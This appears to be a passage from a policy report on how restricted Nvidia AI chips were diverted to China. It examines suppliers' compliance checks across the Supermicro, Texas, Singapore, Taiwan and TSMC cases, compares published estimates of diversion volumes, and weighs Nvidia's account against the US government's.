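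After Sun's plea, Supermicro repeated that it was not a defendant and said that the case had not affected its business operations. The company's shares had fallen about 12% in after-hours trading on the day of the arrests in March, Fortune (2026) reported.

### A deceived company, or one that could not restrain its sellers?

Liang says insiders deceived Supermicro, and the allegations give this considerable support. Nobody would make thousands of replica servers to fool a compliance team that was willing to ignore violations. The forged leases and secret messages also make sense only if the staff were asking questions and could cause trouble. Prosecutors treat the compliance team as a target of the deception, and they have charged individuals rather than the company.

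But Supermicro's compliance staff are only part of the company. Liaw was a director and one of its most senior people, and Fortune describes him as a close confidant of Liang, whom prosecutors have not accused of anything. It seems odd to say that insiders deceived the company when one of them helped govern it. Whether the law attributes Liaw's knowledge to Supermicro is a separate question.

The other reading is that Supermicro's controls worked on ordinary employees and customers but not on its most powerful sellers. The best evidence for this is that, according to prosecutors, staff were worried enough to put shipments on hold, but two people who wanted the sales to go ahead got them moving again. If a senior vice-president could lift a hold, or put enough pressure on the person who decided, the compliance team could delay a sale but not prevent it.

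Liaw's position would have made that pressure hard to resist even if he never gave an order. A compliance officer who refused to release a shipment would have been opposing a founder who sat on the company's board. Company-1 was also a large customer, spending an average of $1.25 billion a year, and Supermicro's total sales were about $22 billion in the year to June 2025. Losing that customer would have hurt Supermicro, so many people who knew nothing about any diversion still had a reason to want the holds lifted.

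Knowing why the holds were lifted would help decide between the two readings. If compliance staff released the shipments themselves because the forged leases and false end-user documents had convinced them, then deception explains most of what happened, and the remedy is to check such documents with outsiders. If someone overruled them while they still had doubts, better document checks would not have helped. Supermicro would have needed to give the decision to someone Liaw could not overrule or dismiss.

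On the present evidence, both probably happened. The false documents suggest that the defendants had to persuade the compliance staff and could not just ignore them. The alleged choice of a friendly auditor suggests that they also had some control over the checks. The auditor allegation is more damaging for Supermicro because a company controls who picks its auditors, whereas any company can fall for a good forgery.

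## What did suppliers' checks miss in other cases?

Supermicro's checks allegedly failed partly because company insiders worked against them. In most other cases, nobody has accused the supplier's staff, so those cases better show what ordinary checks can miss. On 16 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce and Department of Justice said that the government had charged seventeen people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under President Trump. Singapore and Taiwan have also brought cases. Some of the US charges may not hold. EconoTimes found guilty pleas and judgments across five of the prosecutions, but also one ruling that excluded key evidence.

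Suppliers seldom publish what they checked about a particular buyer. Court documents mostly describe what the buyer said, so readers often have to infer the supplier's checks from the lies the buyer allegedly told to pass them.

### American buyers

In the best-established case, from Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department disclosed the pleas in December 2025, when it announced Operation Gatekeeper. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), a secondary account, reports that Hsu bought Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad labelled as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". Prosecutors valued the chips at $160 million or more, but that figure includes attempted exports, so it is not the value of what reached China.

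It is less clear what Hsu told the North Carolina supplier. In related charges against two other men, prosecutors alleged that buyers had said the chips were for customers in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand that needed no licence. After the sale, workers at a US warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with the label of SANDKYAN, a company that does not exist. The new labels could have fooled a customs officer or a freight company, but the supplier's chance to stop the scheme came before the sale, when it decided whether the buyer was plausible.

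Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". A credit check might have revealed that, but suppliers run credit checks to find out whether they will be paid, so a shell company that pays in advance passes easily. Asking where the money came from would have been more useful, since the Justice Department said investigators had traced more than $50 million of the funding to China.

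An American delivery address also makes a buyer look safer. A sale within the United States needs no export licence, so the staff who screen exports may never see it. The seller still breaks the law if it knows the buyer plans to export the chips illegally, but it has fewer chances to find out. Nvidia told CNBC after the announcement that even sales of its older products on the secondary market faced strict scrutiny. It is unclear who would scrutinise a resale between two companies that have never dealt with Nvidia.

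In a case that prosecutors in Tampa announced in November 2025, the buyer was a company called Janford Realtor, which they say had never completed a property deal. Dennis reports that 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips went to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and that agents stopped another 50 H200s. These are allegations unless a defendant has admitted them or a court has found them proven. An estate agent ordering hundreds of AI processors is at least as odd as the example in BIS's guidance of a bakery buying lasers.

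However, a red flag doesn't help if the seller chooses to ignore it. Prosecutors also charged the owner of an Alabama electronics company that they said had supplied the processors. If the charges are true, the company closest to the buyer was part of the scheme. Any supplier further up the chain would have seen only an American reseller with an American customer, and could not have known that anything was wrong without the name "Janford Realtor".

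The case against Greg Lui, who owns the server reseller EarthMade Computer near Los Angeles, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million in servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). No court has found him guilty. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, in 2023 and 2024 he and others used EarthMade to buy restricted servers, sent them through Malaysia and Singapore, and submitted false documents that named acceptable end users and destinations.

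In one alleged transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them to Kuala Lumpur. Another member of the alleged conspiracy later told an official in Malaysia that a buyer in China had received them. Someone in the right position could apparently have found out where the servers went, but the server maker was two or three steps away from the person who told the official.

Prosecutors also say that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies do not usually run AI servers, so those payments should have worried any seller who saw them. But the server maker would have seen only the payments from EarthMade, a Californian reseller whose business seemed to be growing. To learn more, it would have had to ask EarthMade who its customers were and then confirm the answer with them.

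Prosecutors have not named the server maker, so no company has had to explain what checks it made. Kovar notes that EarthMade's website offers many Supermicro-based servers and one Dell model. The listings give reporters a reason to call both companies, but they don't establish who built the machines in the indictment.

### The promises in Singapore

The Singapore Police Force (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, three executives of the Aperia Group falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it was buying. The charge sheets for the Dell and Supermicro purchases also allege that the buyers falsely promised the servers would go only to the authorised recipients, according to techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro* (March 2025).

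The suppliers had evidently obtained a statement about the right thing, whether the buyer would keep the machines, but nobody can verify that on the day of sale. A supplier can check whether the buyer has somewhere to put the machines, and can go back later to see if they are there.

On 13 November 2026 police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, who held senior posts at two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the transactions from May 2024 to February 2025, which works out to roughly one a week, averaging 22 servers each. If the charges are accurate, Aperia was steadily selling servers that its suppliers understood it was running, and a visitor who counted the servers partway through should have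 found a large shortfall.

A separate set of charges concerns the company Luxuriate Your Life. Li Ming, whom police describe as its controller, allegedly told Supermicro in November 2023 that he was an employee and that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Even if Supermicro believed him, it still needed the lessees' names, because a company that leases a server and runs it is the end user. Supermicro might also have asked about Luxuriate Your Life's experience with data centres, since its name does not suggest that kind of business.

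As far as anyone has disclosed, the suppliers did not bring any of this to light. An anonymous tip-off started the investigation. The informant could have worked for a supplier, a freight company or a rival. The government has said only that no foreign country asked it to investigate.

The suspects are accused of breaking Singapore's law against fraud. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Prosecutors there therefore need to prove that the buyers deceived the suppliers, but not that any chip reached China. The police say that companies under investigation sent servers on to Malaysia, and in November 2026 they were still trying to establish whether the servers had gone further. The first four defendants had not entered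 pleas by July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money* (2026).

Prosecutors treat Dell, Supermicro and Asus as the targets of the alleged fraud. A supplier in that position would normally be expected to help investigators, but Singapore complained of "limited cooperation" from Supermicro in its wider investigation, which also covers Megaspeed. Singaporean officials raised the problem with US authorities on 7 July 2025 and repeatedly from September. Supermicro told Fortune that it had voluntarily provided information and engaged with all of Singapore's requests (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend, says Megaspeed was 'never' its customer*).

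The two accounts are compatible if Supermicro replied to every request but left out much of what the police wanted. Its lawyers may have had reasons for caution, since US prosecutors were also interested in its sales. But the police needed records from outside Singapore to trace the servers, and Supermicro was well placed to supply some of them. In the same month, the company said it was working with authorities to combat diversion and "maintains a robust compliance program" (Prior, 2026, *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's (NASDAQ: SMCI) Cooperation Claims*). The ministry's complaint is better evidence than that general assurance, but the ministry has not published the correspondence that would settle the matter.

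### Forged inspections in Taiwan

Site visits are one of the better checks available to a supplier, but the manager who approves a sale usually only reads a report of the visit, which can be forged. In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors allege that the group used forged records of data-centre inspections to get the servers cleared for shipment. Gerut reports that 74 of the servers reached China and that customs officers intercepted the rest.

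The defendants include two former employees of Supermicro in Taiwan and one of Nvidia. It is for the court to decide whether they were in a position to make the forgeries more convincing. If a supplier's local office both wins the sale and inspects the buyer, head office relies on the same few people for both. It could send an inspector from another country, or ask the electricity company whether the site has as much power as the buyer claims.

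Unauthorised exports of AI chips to China are not currently a crime in Taiwan, so the former employees face charges of forgery and breach of trust. The shipments could have broken US law, because the EAR apply to restricted American chips even after they leave the United States.

### TSMC and the Huawei processor

A server maker needs to know where a finished machine is going, but a foundry such as TSMC also has to work out what it is making. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found TSMC silicon inside the Ascend 910B, an AI processor made by the Chinese technology company Huawei. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Reuters reported that TSMC had matched the silicon to a design it was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, and had stopped shipments to Sophgo.

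TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and that it had itself told the Commerce Department about the problem. The first statement is accurate if "supplied" means sold to Huawei directly, but TSMC's silicon was still in Huawei's product. Telling the department counts in TSMC's favour, although TechInsights had already made the discovery. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a report to show this. If TSMC's match was right, Sophgo's account does not explain how a chip made to its order got into Huawei's processor. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, but that was an agency's judgement, not a court's.

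Screening Sophgo's name would not have helped in 2024, because the company was not yet on the list. TSMC also had whatever Sophgo had told it about the chip's performance and purpose. BIS evidently considers such statements a weak point in suppliers' checks. Its November 2026 rule prevents foundries from relying on a customer's specifications to judge how powerful a design is, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026). TSMC reportedly responded by pausing some shipments to Chinese designers.

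Unlike a server maker, a foundry has the chip's design, so it can measure the chip and estimate how many transistors it contains. A very large, dense chip is unlikely to be a component for an ordinary device. TSMC could therefore have checked part of Sophgo's story using the design it already had, although it could not have identified Huawei from it.

TSMC may have broken US law even if Sophgo deceived it. If the chip exceeded the performance limits, TSMC needed a licence to make it for a Chinese company, regardless of who ended up with it. The government does not have to prove knowledge to hold a company civilly liable for lacking a licence. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in April 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating and that a penalty could exceed $1 billion. TSMC said it was cooperating. BIS does not appear to have announced an outcome.

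### Press investigation: Chinese-owned companies in California

Two further cases come from journalists and rest mainly on company and procurement records. In the first, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported on 25 November that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers, RiCloud AI and Aivres, had Chinese owners. It also found that some of the chips had been leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia. The US government has not accused RiCloud AI or Aivres of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California firms* (2026).

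*CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lists RiCloud as a "preferred partner", which gives it priority access to chips and technical support. RiCloud's parent is a Chinese company, Yuxing InfoTech. ChinaTechNews.com's *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that a second company changed its name after its parent went on a US blacklist. CBS also reported that RiCloud's chief executive had graduated from a Chinese military university, but that is poor evidence of where a server will go, and ownership is much more relevant.

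Nvidia's check may not have failed here. CBS worked partly from corporate filings, and Nvidia could have read the same filings, concluded that the sales were legal and gone ahead. That conclusion would probably have been right, because the export rules apply when a chip leaves the United States and the Entity List covers foreign parties. A Chinese-owned company can therefore generally take delivery of restricted chips in California without a licence. Nvidia would have broken the law if it had known that the buyer was about to export the chips unlawfully, but CBS's findings do not establish that it knew.

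The later deals in Southeast Asia are harder to classify. If one of these companies had sold servers in 2025 to an Indonesian business with Indonesian owners, the exporter's Chinese parent would not by itself have made a licence necessary, because the rule depended on who owned the company receiving the goods. If the Californian company had instead shipped servers to its own data centre in Malaysia and rented out time on them, the export would have needed a licence, because the company would have been the end user and its parent was Chinese. "Leased or sold" could describe either arrangement. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the contracts and the name of whoever was running the machines.

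Under the November 2026 rule, most such shipments now need a licence anyway. A Californian subsidiary might try to use the exception for companies with American headquarters, but the older requirement for companies with Chinese parents would still apply.

Ownership screening is therefore of limited use here unless the supplier does more than the law requires. For instance, Nvidia could sell to a Chinese-owned company on the condition that the chips stay in the United States, and check periodically that they are still there.

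### Press investigation: blacklisted universities

Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reported for Reuters that a university with deep ties to the Chinese military, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, bought two Nvidia H200 chips in October for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). The university researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. A summary of the Reuters story, reposted by lasereye (2026) as *Chinese university on US blacklist bought Nvidia H200 AI chips*, names the seller as Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a local company.

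Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found other universities and institutes that had bought restricted chips or rented computing power that ran on them. Northwestern Polytechnical had five rental contracts. A week later, CNN reported that at least six blacklisted universities had disclosed purchases of restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Two of them, both known for military ties, had done so within the previous few months.

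Procurement records are good evidence that a university agreed to buy something, since it has little reason to invent a purchase that could embarrass its supplier. They are weaker evidence that it received the right goods, and they don't show how the chips entered China.

Somebody probably broke US law in the H200 purchase. Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023, after the controls had taken effect, so the chips could not be left over from an earlier lawful shipment. The United States generally refuses licences for institutions on the Entity List, so the chips were probably either smuggled or diverted to the university by a licensed buyer. The older purchases that CNN found are less clear, because some of the chips may have entered China before the controls.

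These reports don't show that Nvidia broke the law. Its software would have flagged Northwestern Polytechnical immediately if the name had appeared on an order, since the university has been on the list of forbidden customers for 25 years. But the university ordered from a company in its own province, which may have bought from another Chinese trader, and the list couldn't stop a seller in that chain who was willing to ignore it. Jensen Huang's argument about the size of Nvidia's systems doesn't apply to the quantity here, because Nvidia also sells the H200 as a card that fits into an ordinary server, and two of those cards would fit in a suitcase.

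### The checks compared

No supplier is known to have raised the alarm first in any of these cases. This is only limited evidence against suppliers' checks, because a supplier that turns away a suspicious buyer leaves nothing for prosecutors to charge or journalists to find. The table lists the check that each supplier had, or could have used, and what it would have missed. For the US prosecutions and the press investigations, the check listed is an inference, because the suppliers have not said what they did.

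| Case | Check | What it could not reveal | Who uncovered the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Credit and name checks on an American buyer | That the money came from China and the chips would go there | Federal investigators |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | The reseller's own judgement of its customer | Anything the reseller chose to hide, if the charges are right | Federal investigators |
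| EarthMade, Los Angeles | Checks on an American reseller | Who was paying the reseller, and who would run the servers | Federal investigators |
| Aperia, Singapore | A written promise about the end user | Whether the buyer kept the servers after delivery | An anonymous informant |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Records of a data-centre inspection | Whether the inspection had happened as described | Customs officers stopped some of the servers |
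| Sophgo and TSMC | Name screening and the customer's description of the chip | Who would use the finished chip | TechInsights |
| RiCloud AI and Aivres, California | Ownership research | Where the chips would go after a lawful domestic sale | CBS News |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Screening against the Entity List | A buyer whose name never reached the supplier | Reuters |

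## How many chips have been diverted?

Nobody has counted the restricted chips that reached China unlawfully. Selling them is not illegal inside China, so the Chinese police have no reason to look, and US officials can do little investigating there. Researchers start from the known cases and estimate how many went undetected. Their central estimates are in the hundreds of thousands of chips, but the clearest admitted case, in Texas, supports a figure of fewer than 2,000.

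The estimates also use different units, including chips, dollars and H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a newer B200 as more than two, so a total in H100-equivalents can rise even if the number of diverted chips doesn't.

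Nearly all the figures cover only chips that physically entered China. They leave out remote use and unlicensed sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

### The 2025 estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. In October 2023, they had estimated only a 50% chance that the 2024 total would exceed 12,500.

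They modelled two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers or chip designers, and send part of the hardware on. For each kind, they multiplied factors such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each one sells in a year. Since they did not know these values, they had a computer repeat the calculation many times, each time picking every value at random from a plausible range. The median is the middle result.

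The ranges came mostly from press reports. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, those selling servers listed about 1,200 chips on average, and those selling cards listed about 400. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips, close to the paper's figure of around 100,000. But some listings were probably fake, and sellers who state their stock may exaggerate it or have more chips than those who don't. Grunewald and Fist called the data "patchy and likely unreliable" and used it mainly to show that a market existed.

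They also warned that their estimate was a range of possible outcomes rather than a sum of confirmed cases. They estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired in 2024, so smuggling could have been either a minor or a major source of supply.

### The 2026 estimates

The most detailed recent estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. It puts the amount smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate for the number of physical chips is about 466,000. The smuggled chips would provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power but about 3% of the world's.

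Epoch AI reached this figure from two directions. On the diversion side it listed public allegations, which came to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody detected. The scaling matters most. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China:

- If investigators and reporters detect 80% of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000.
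- If they detect 25%, it is 600,000.
- If they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million.

Epoch AI based its middle value of about 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is a reasonable guess, but not evidence about servers.

Epoch AI's resale method multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This method gave a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the diversion method.

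The agreement among the three estimates offers only limited reassurance, because they are closer to one line of work with updates than to three independent measurements. Epoch AI's two methods both draw on press reports and include some of the same smuggling cases. Its resale method also borrows heavily from Grunewald and Fist, and ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents starts from their 2024 figure. Epoch AI averaged the results of its two methods, which narrows the range. Taken separately, the methods gave a range of 180,000 to 2.3 million, which is probably the safer guide.

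Trade records can be used to look for diversion without guessing what share of smuggling is detected. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers who lied to Malaysian customs about the goods or their destination would produce such a gap. However, two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different treatment of goods in transit, and some of the servers may have held no restricted chips.

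The Financial Times put sales of smuggled Nvidia chips at $1 billion in three months of 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit networks, reported a much smaller total because it counted only what it could find in documents. It found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, plus 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought, and said this almost certainly understated the total.

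| Source | Period | What it counts | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | Dollars, through Malaysia only | $3.2 billion | None |
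| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | Dollars | $1 billion | None |
| C4ADS | 2023–25 | Dollars, documented shipments only | $13.4 million | None |

A still larger allegation appeared in November 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites a report by The Information that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than the total on Epoch AI's list, but the claim comes from two unnamed people who know her, and some of the chips may also be counted among Megaspeed's own purchases.

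### Turning dollars into chips

Court documents usually give values in dollars. Dividing a value by the price of a server and multiplying by eight, the number of chips in a standard AI server, gives an estimate of the number of chips. The estimate depends heavily on the server price used.

Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes a Chinese appliance company that ordered 300 eight-chip H100 servers for $120 million, or $400,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth $12 million in October 2026, also an average of $400,000 each. The table applies a range of prices to the $510 million of servers that prosecutors in the Supermicro case say reached China in spring 2025.

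| Price per server | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 2,040 | 16,300 |
| $350,000 | 1,460 | 11,700 |
| $400,000 | 1,275 | 10,200 |
| $500,000 | 1,020 | 8,200 |

The appliance company's price probably included a smuggler's mark-up, while the $510 million is presumably what the buyer paid Supermicro, which suggests a lower price per server and therefore more chips. Epoch AI's figures for the case imply about $250,000 a server. But some of the servers held B200s, which cost more than H100s, so $350,000 is a reasonable but rough middle value. That price implies about 11,700 chips, or about 20,600 H100-equivalents with the mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes.

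### What the court documents support

The firmest figure is the 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, which Epoch AI takes from the plea deal in the Texas case.

Charges filed in other cases allege that more chips were diverted. At $350,000 a server, the Supermicro shipments come to 11,700 chips, and the $300 million alleged in the Los Angeles case comes to about 6,900. The Tampa case adds 400, and the 74 servers in the Taiwanese case add about 600 if each held eight chips. With the Texas chips, the total is roughly 21,000. This total excludes the Singapore cases because the police there have not established that the servers went beyond Malaysia.

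This total uses a cautious reading of the Supermicro charges. Prosecutors, as quoted by Epoch AI, say that "most" of the servers the Southeast Asian company ordered went to China. If "most" means just over half of the $2.5 billion, the total rises to about 38,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips is still about twelve times as large. Nearly all of the difference comes from press reports and inferences about undetected smuggling.

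### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia disputes one of the largest items on Epoch AI's list. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them when it checked Megaspeed's sites in late 2025, and Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as allegedly missing. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Jensen Huang has said the company "counted every one", according to Grunewald. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

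If Nvidia is right, the total alleged on Epoch AI's list falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. The final estimate would fall by less, because the model already allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 went to China. As Nvidia argues, a chip its staff could not find was not necessarily diverted. But the company has not said how many chips it found in the additional warehouses, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that its team had not physically verified every chip.

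Nvidia also argues more broadly that building data centres without its support makes no sense. That may well be true for buyers who need very large, reliable systems. But Grunewald and Fist reviewed press reports of Chinese customers paying about as much as American buyers, or somewhat more, for chips without that support, so those customers evidently thought the chips were worth having.

### Why the 879,000 approved chips do not count

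The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. These figures are much larger than the estimates of diverted chips, but they refer to licensed sales, so they do not belong in a total for diversion.

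Only some of the approved chips were for companies that the US government links to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. These four companies, all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. The department added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

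Most of the approved chips may never have been shipped. The records listed them as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May 2026, and Grunewald estimated in November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of quarterly revenue from H200 and related sales in China, so the number may be somewhat higher. The approvals began in December 2025, just as the period covered by the main smuggling estimates was ending.

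Some of the licensed chips could still be diverted later. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said Nvidia's applications named two suspected "smuggling fronts", Maginfra and New Matrix. This deserves investigation, but it is a politician's suspicion about two firms and doesn't include a count of diverted chips.

### Which claims do the numbers refute?

Even without an estimate of how many chips were diverted, the Texas guilty pleas refute the claim that there is "no evidence" of diversion. The claim was already hard to defend when Huang made it in May 2025, because Singapore's charges against three men that February and reporters' interviews with Chinese sellers were evidence, though not proof.

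The "isolated cases" claim is weaker and harder to test, because it depends on the number of separate schemes as well as the number of chips. A single scheme that moved 50,000 chips would still be an isolated case. As a rough test, the description would be fair if two or three schemes had diverted a few thousand chips, and false if several unconnected schemes had diverted tens of thousands. Both claims would hold only if the total were close to zero and there were no credible case of diversion.

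The claim that diversion is limited to "isolated cases" is very probably false. The admitted Texas shipments alone don't disprove it, but the 21,000 chips in the court documents come from five separate cases and would disprove it if prosecutors prove their charges. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, about 211,000 chips, would be far too many for the claim to hold. For it to be true, most of the pending prosecutions would have to fail, and many of the Chinese sellers who described their stock to reporters must have made it up.

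## Why do company and government accounts disagree?

By December 2026, both Nvidia and the US government accepted that smugglers were getting restricted chips into China. Nvidia still maintained that it had followed the rules, while officials and legislators said its checks had gaps. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement is about how thoroughly a supplier should have to check for smuggling.

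### The October 2026 criticism

In *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Engadget, 2 October), Dent (2026) wrote that US officials had "reportedly highlighted gaps" in Nvidia's due diligence. "Reportedly" suggests that Engadget was relaying another account, so this is second-hand evidence and much weaker than a statement issued by an agency. Readers can't test the claim without knowing which checks the officials meant and what they had seen.

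Named critics have been more specific, mainly about Megaspeed. In October 2025 Aaron Bartnick, a technology-security official under President Biden, said that Megaspeed had raised "many red flags", including its claims about its ownership and its possible ties to sanctioned organisations, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. A letter published by the Office of Senator Cotton described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, where the few employees rarely saw the executives. It also described a Malaysian data centre where US officials had found controlled chips still in boxes. The letter took these details from a report, so it does not independently confirm them, but anyone who visited the offices could have checked whether they were nearly empty.

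If officials had similar problems in mind in October 2026, they were objecting to how Nvidia chose and supervised customers. Checking customers' names against government lists would not have shown that an office was empty.

### Do the two sides answer different questions?

Nvidia mostly describes what it believed and did, while investigators mostly describe where the chips went, so both can be right. The New York Times traced nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips to three companies in China linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). That would be about 3,200 chips if each server held eight. Nvidia replied that it had followed the rules and would add stronger chip tracking. Even if the newspaper was right about every server, Nvidia could still have obeyed the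 law if several buyers had lied one after another.

This accounts for much of the disagreement, but the two sides also differ on basic facts. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that Alice Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed. The Commerce and Justice Departments call her its chief executive. The letter from Cotton's office names James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai, as chief executive. Huang and Tan may have held the post at different times, but a supplier that is unsure who runs a customer can't be very confident about who controls it.

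It is also hard to say what Nvidia as a company believed, because its senior people did not all know the same things. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reports that Tim Teter, the general counsel, thought Jensen Huang had withheld information from him.

Evidence about where chips are should also change what a company believes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate he had probably become aware around 2025 that people might be smuggling Nvidia chips into China. That date is too vague to show whether he already suspected smuggling in May 2025, when he said there was no evidence of diversion. Once he did suspect it, he needed stronger evidence than before to believe that particular customers were honest.

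### How far can a supplier see?

Nvidia's other defence is that it sells mainly to computer makers and distributors and has limited knowledge of where its chips go next. Megaspeed's later purchases support this. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg found $787 million of Nvidia chips reaching Megaspeed after Nvidia blocked it in 2025, or roughly 15,700 chips at $50,000 each. If Bloomberg counted from June and Teter is right that the block came in October, some of those chips arrived before the block. But if other companies supplied Megaspeed after the block, Nvidia's refusal to sell was not enough to keep its chips from Megaspeed.

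Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, suggests that one of those suppliers may have been Aivres, the Californian server company with a Chinese owner. Aivres had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. If he is right, Nvidia had a good reason to ask Aivres about Megaspeed, because Aivres was an existing connection, not a shell company set up to get round the block.

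What Nvidia knows also depends partly on how hard it looks. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, compiled by a company called Big Trade Data, to estimate that Megaspeed had imported 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. A chip company could consult the same kind of records. They contain errors and don't show where a chip went after it arrived, but Nvidia could at least use them to spot a customer that was receiving far more hardware than Nvidia's own sales explained.

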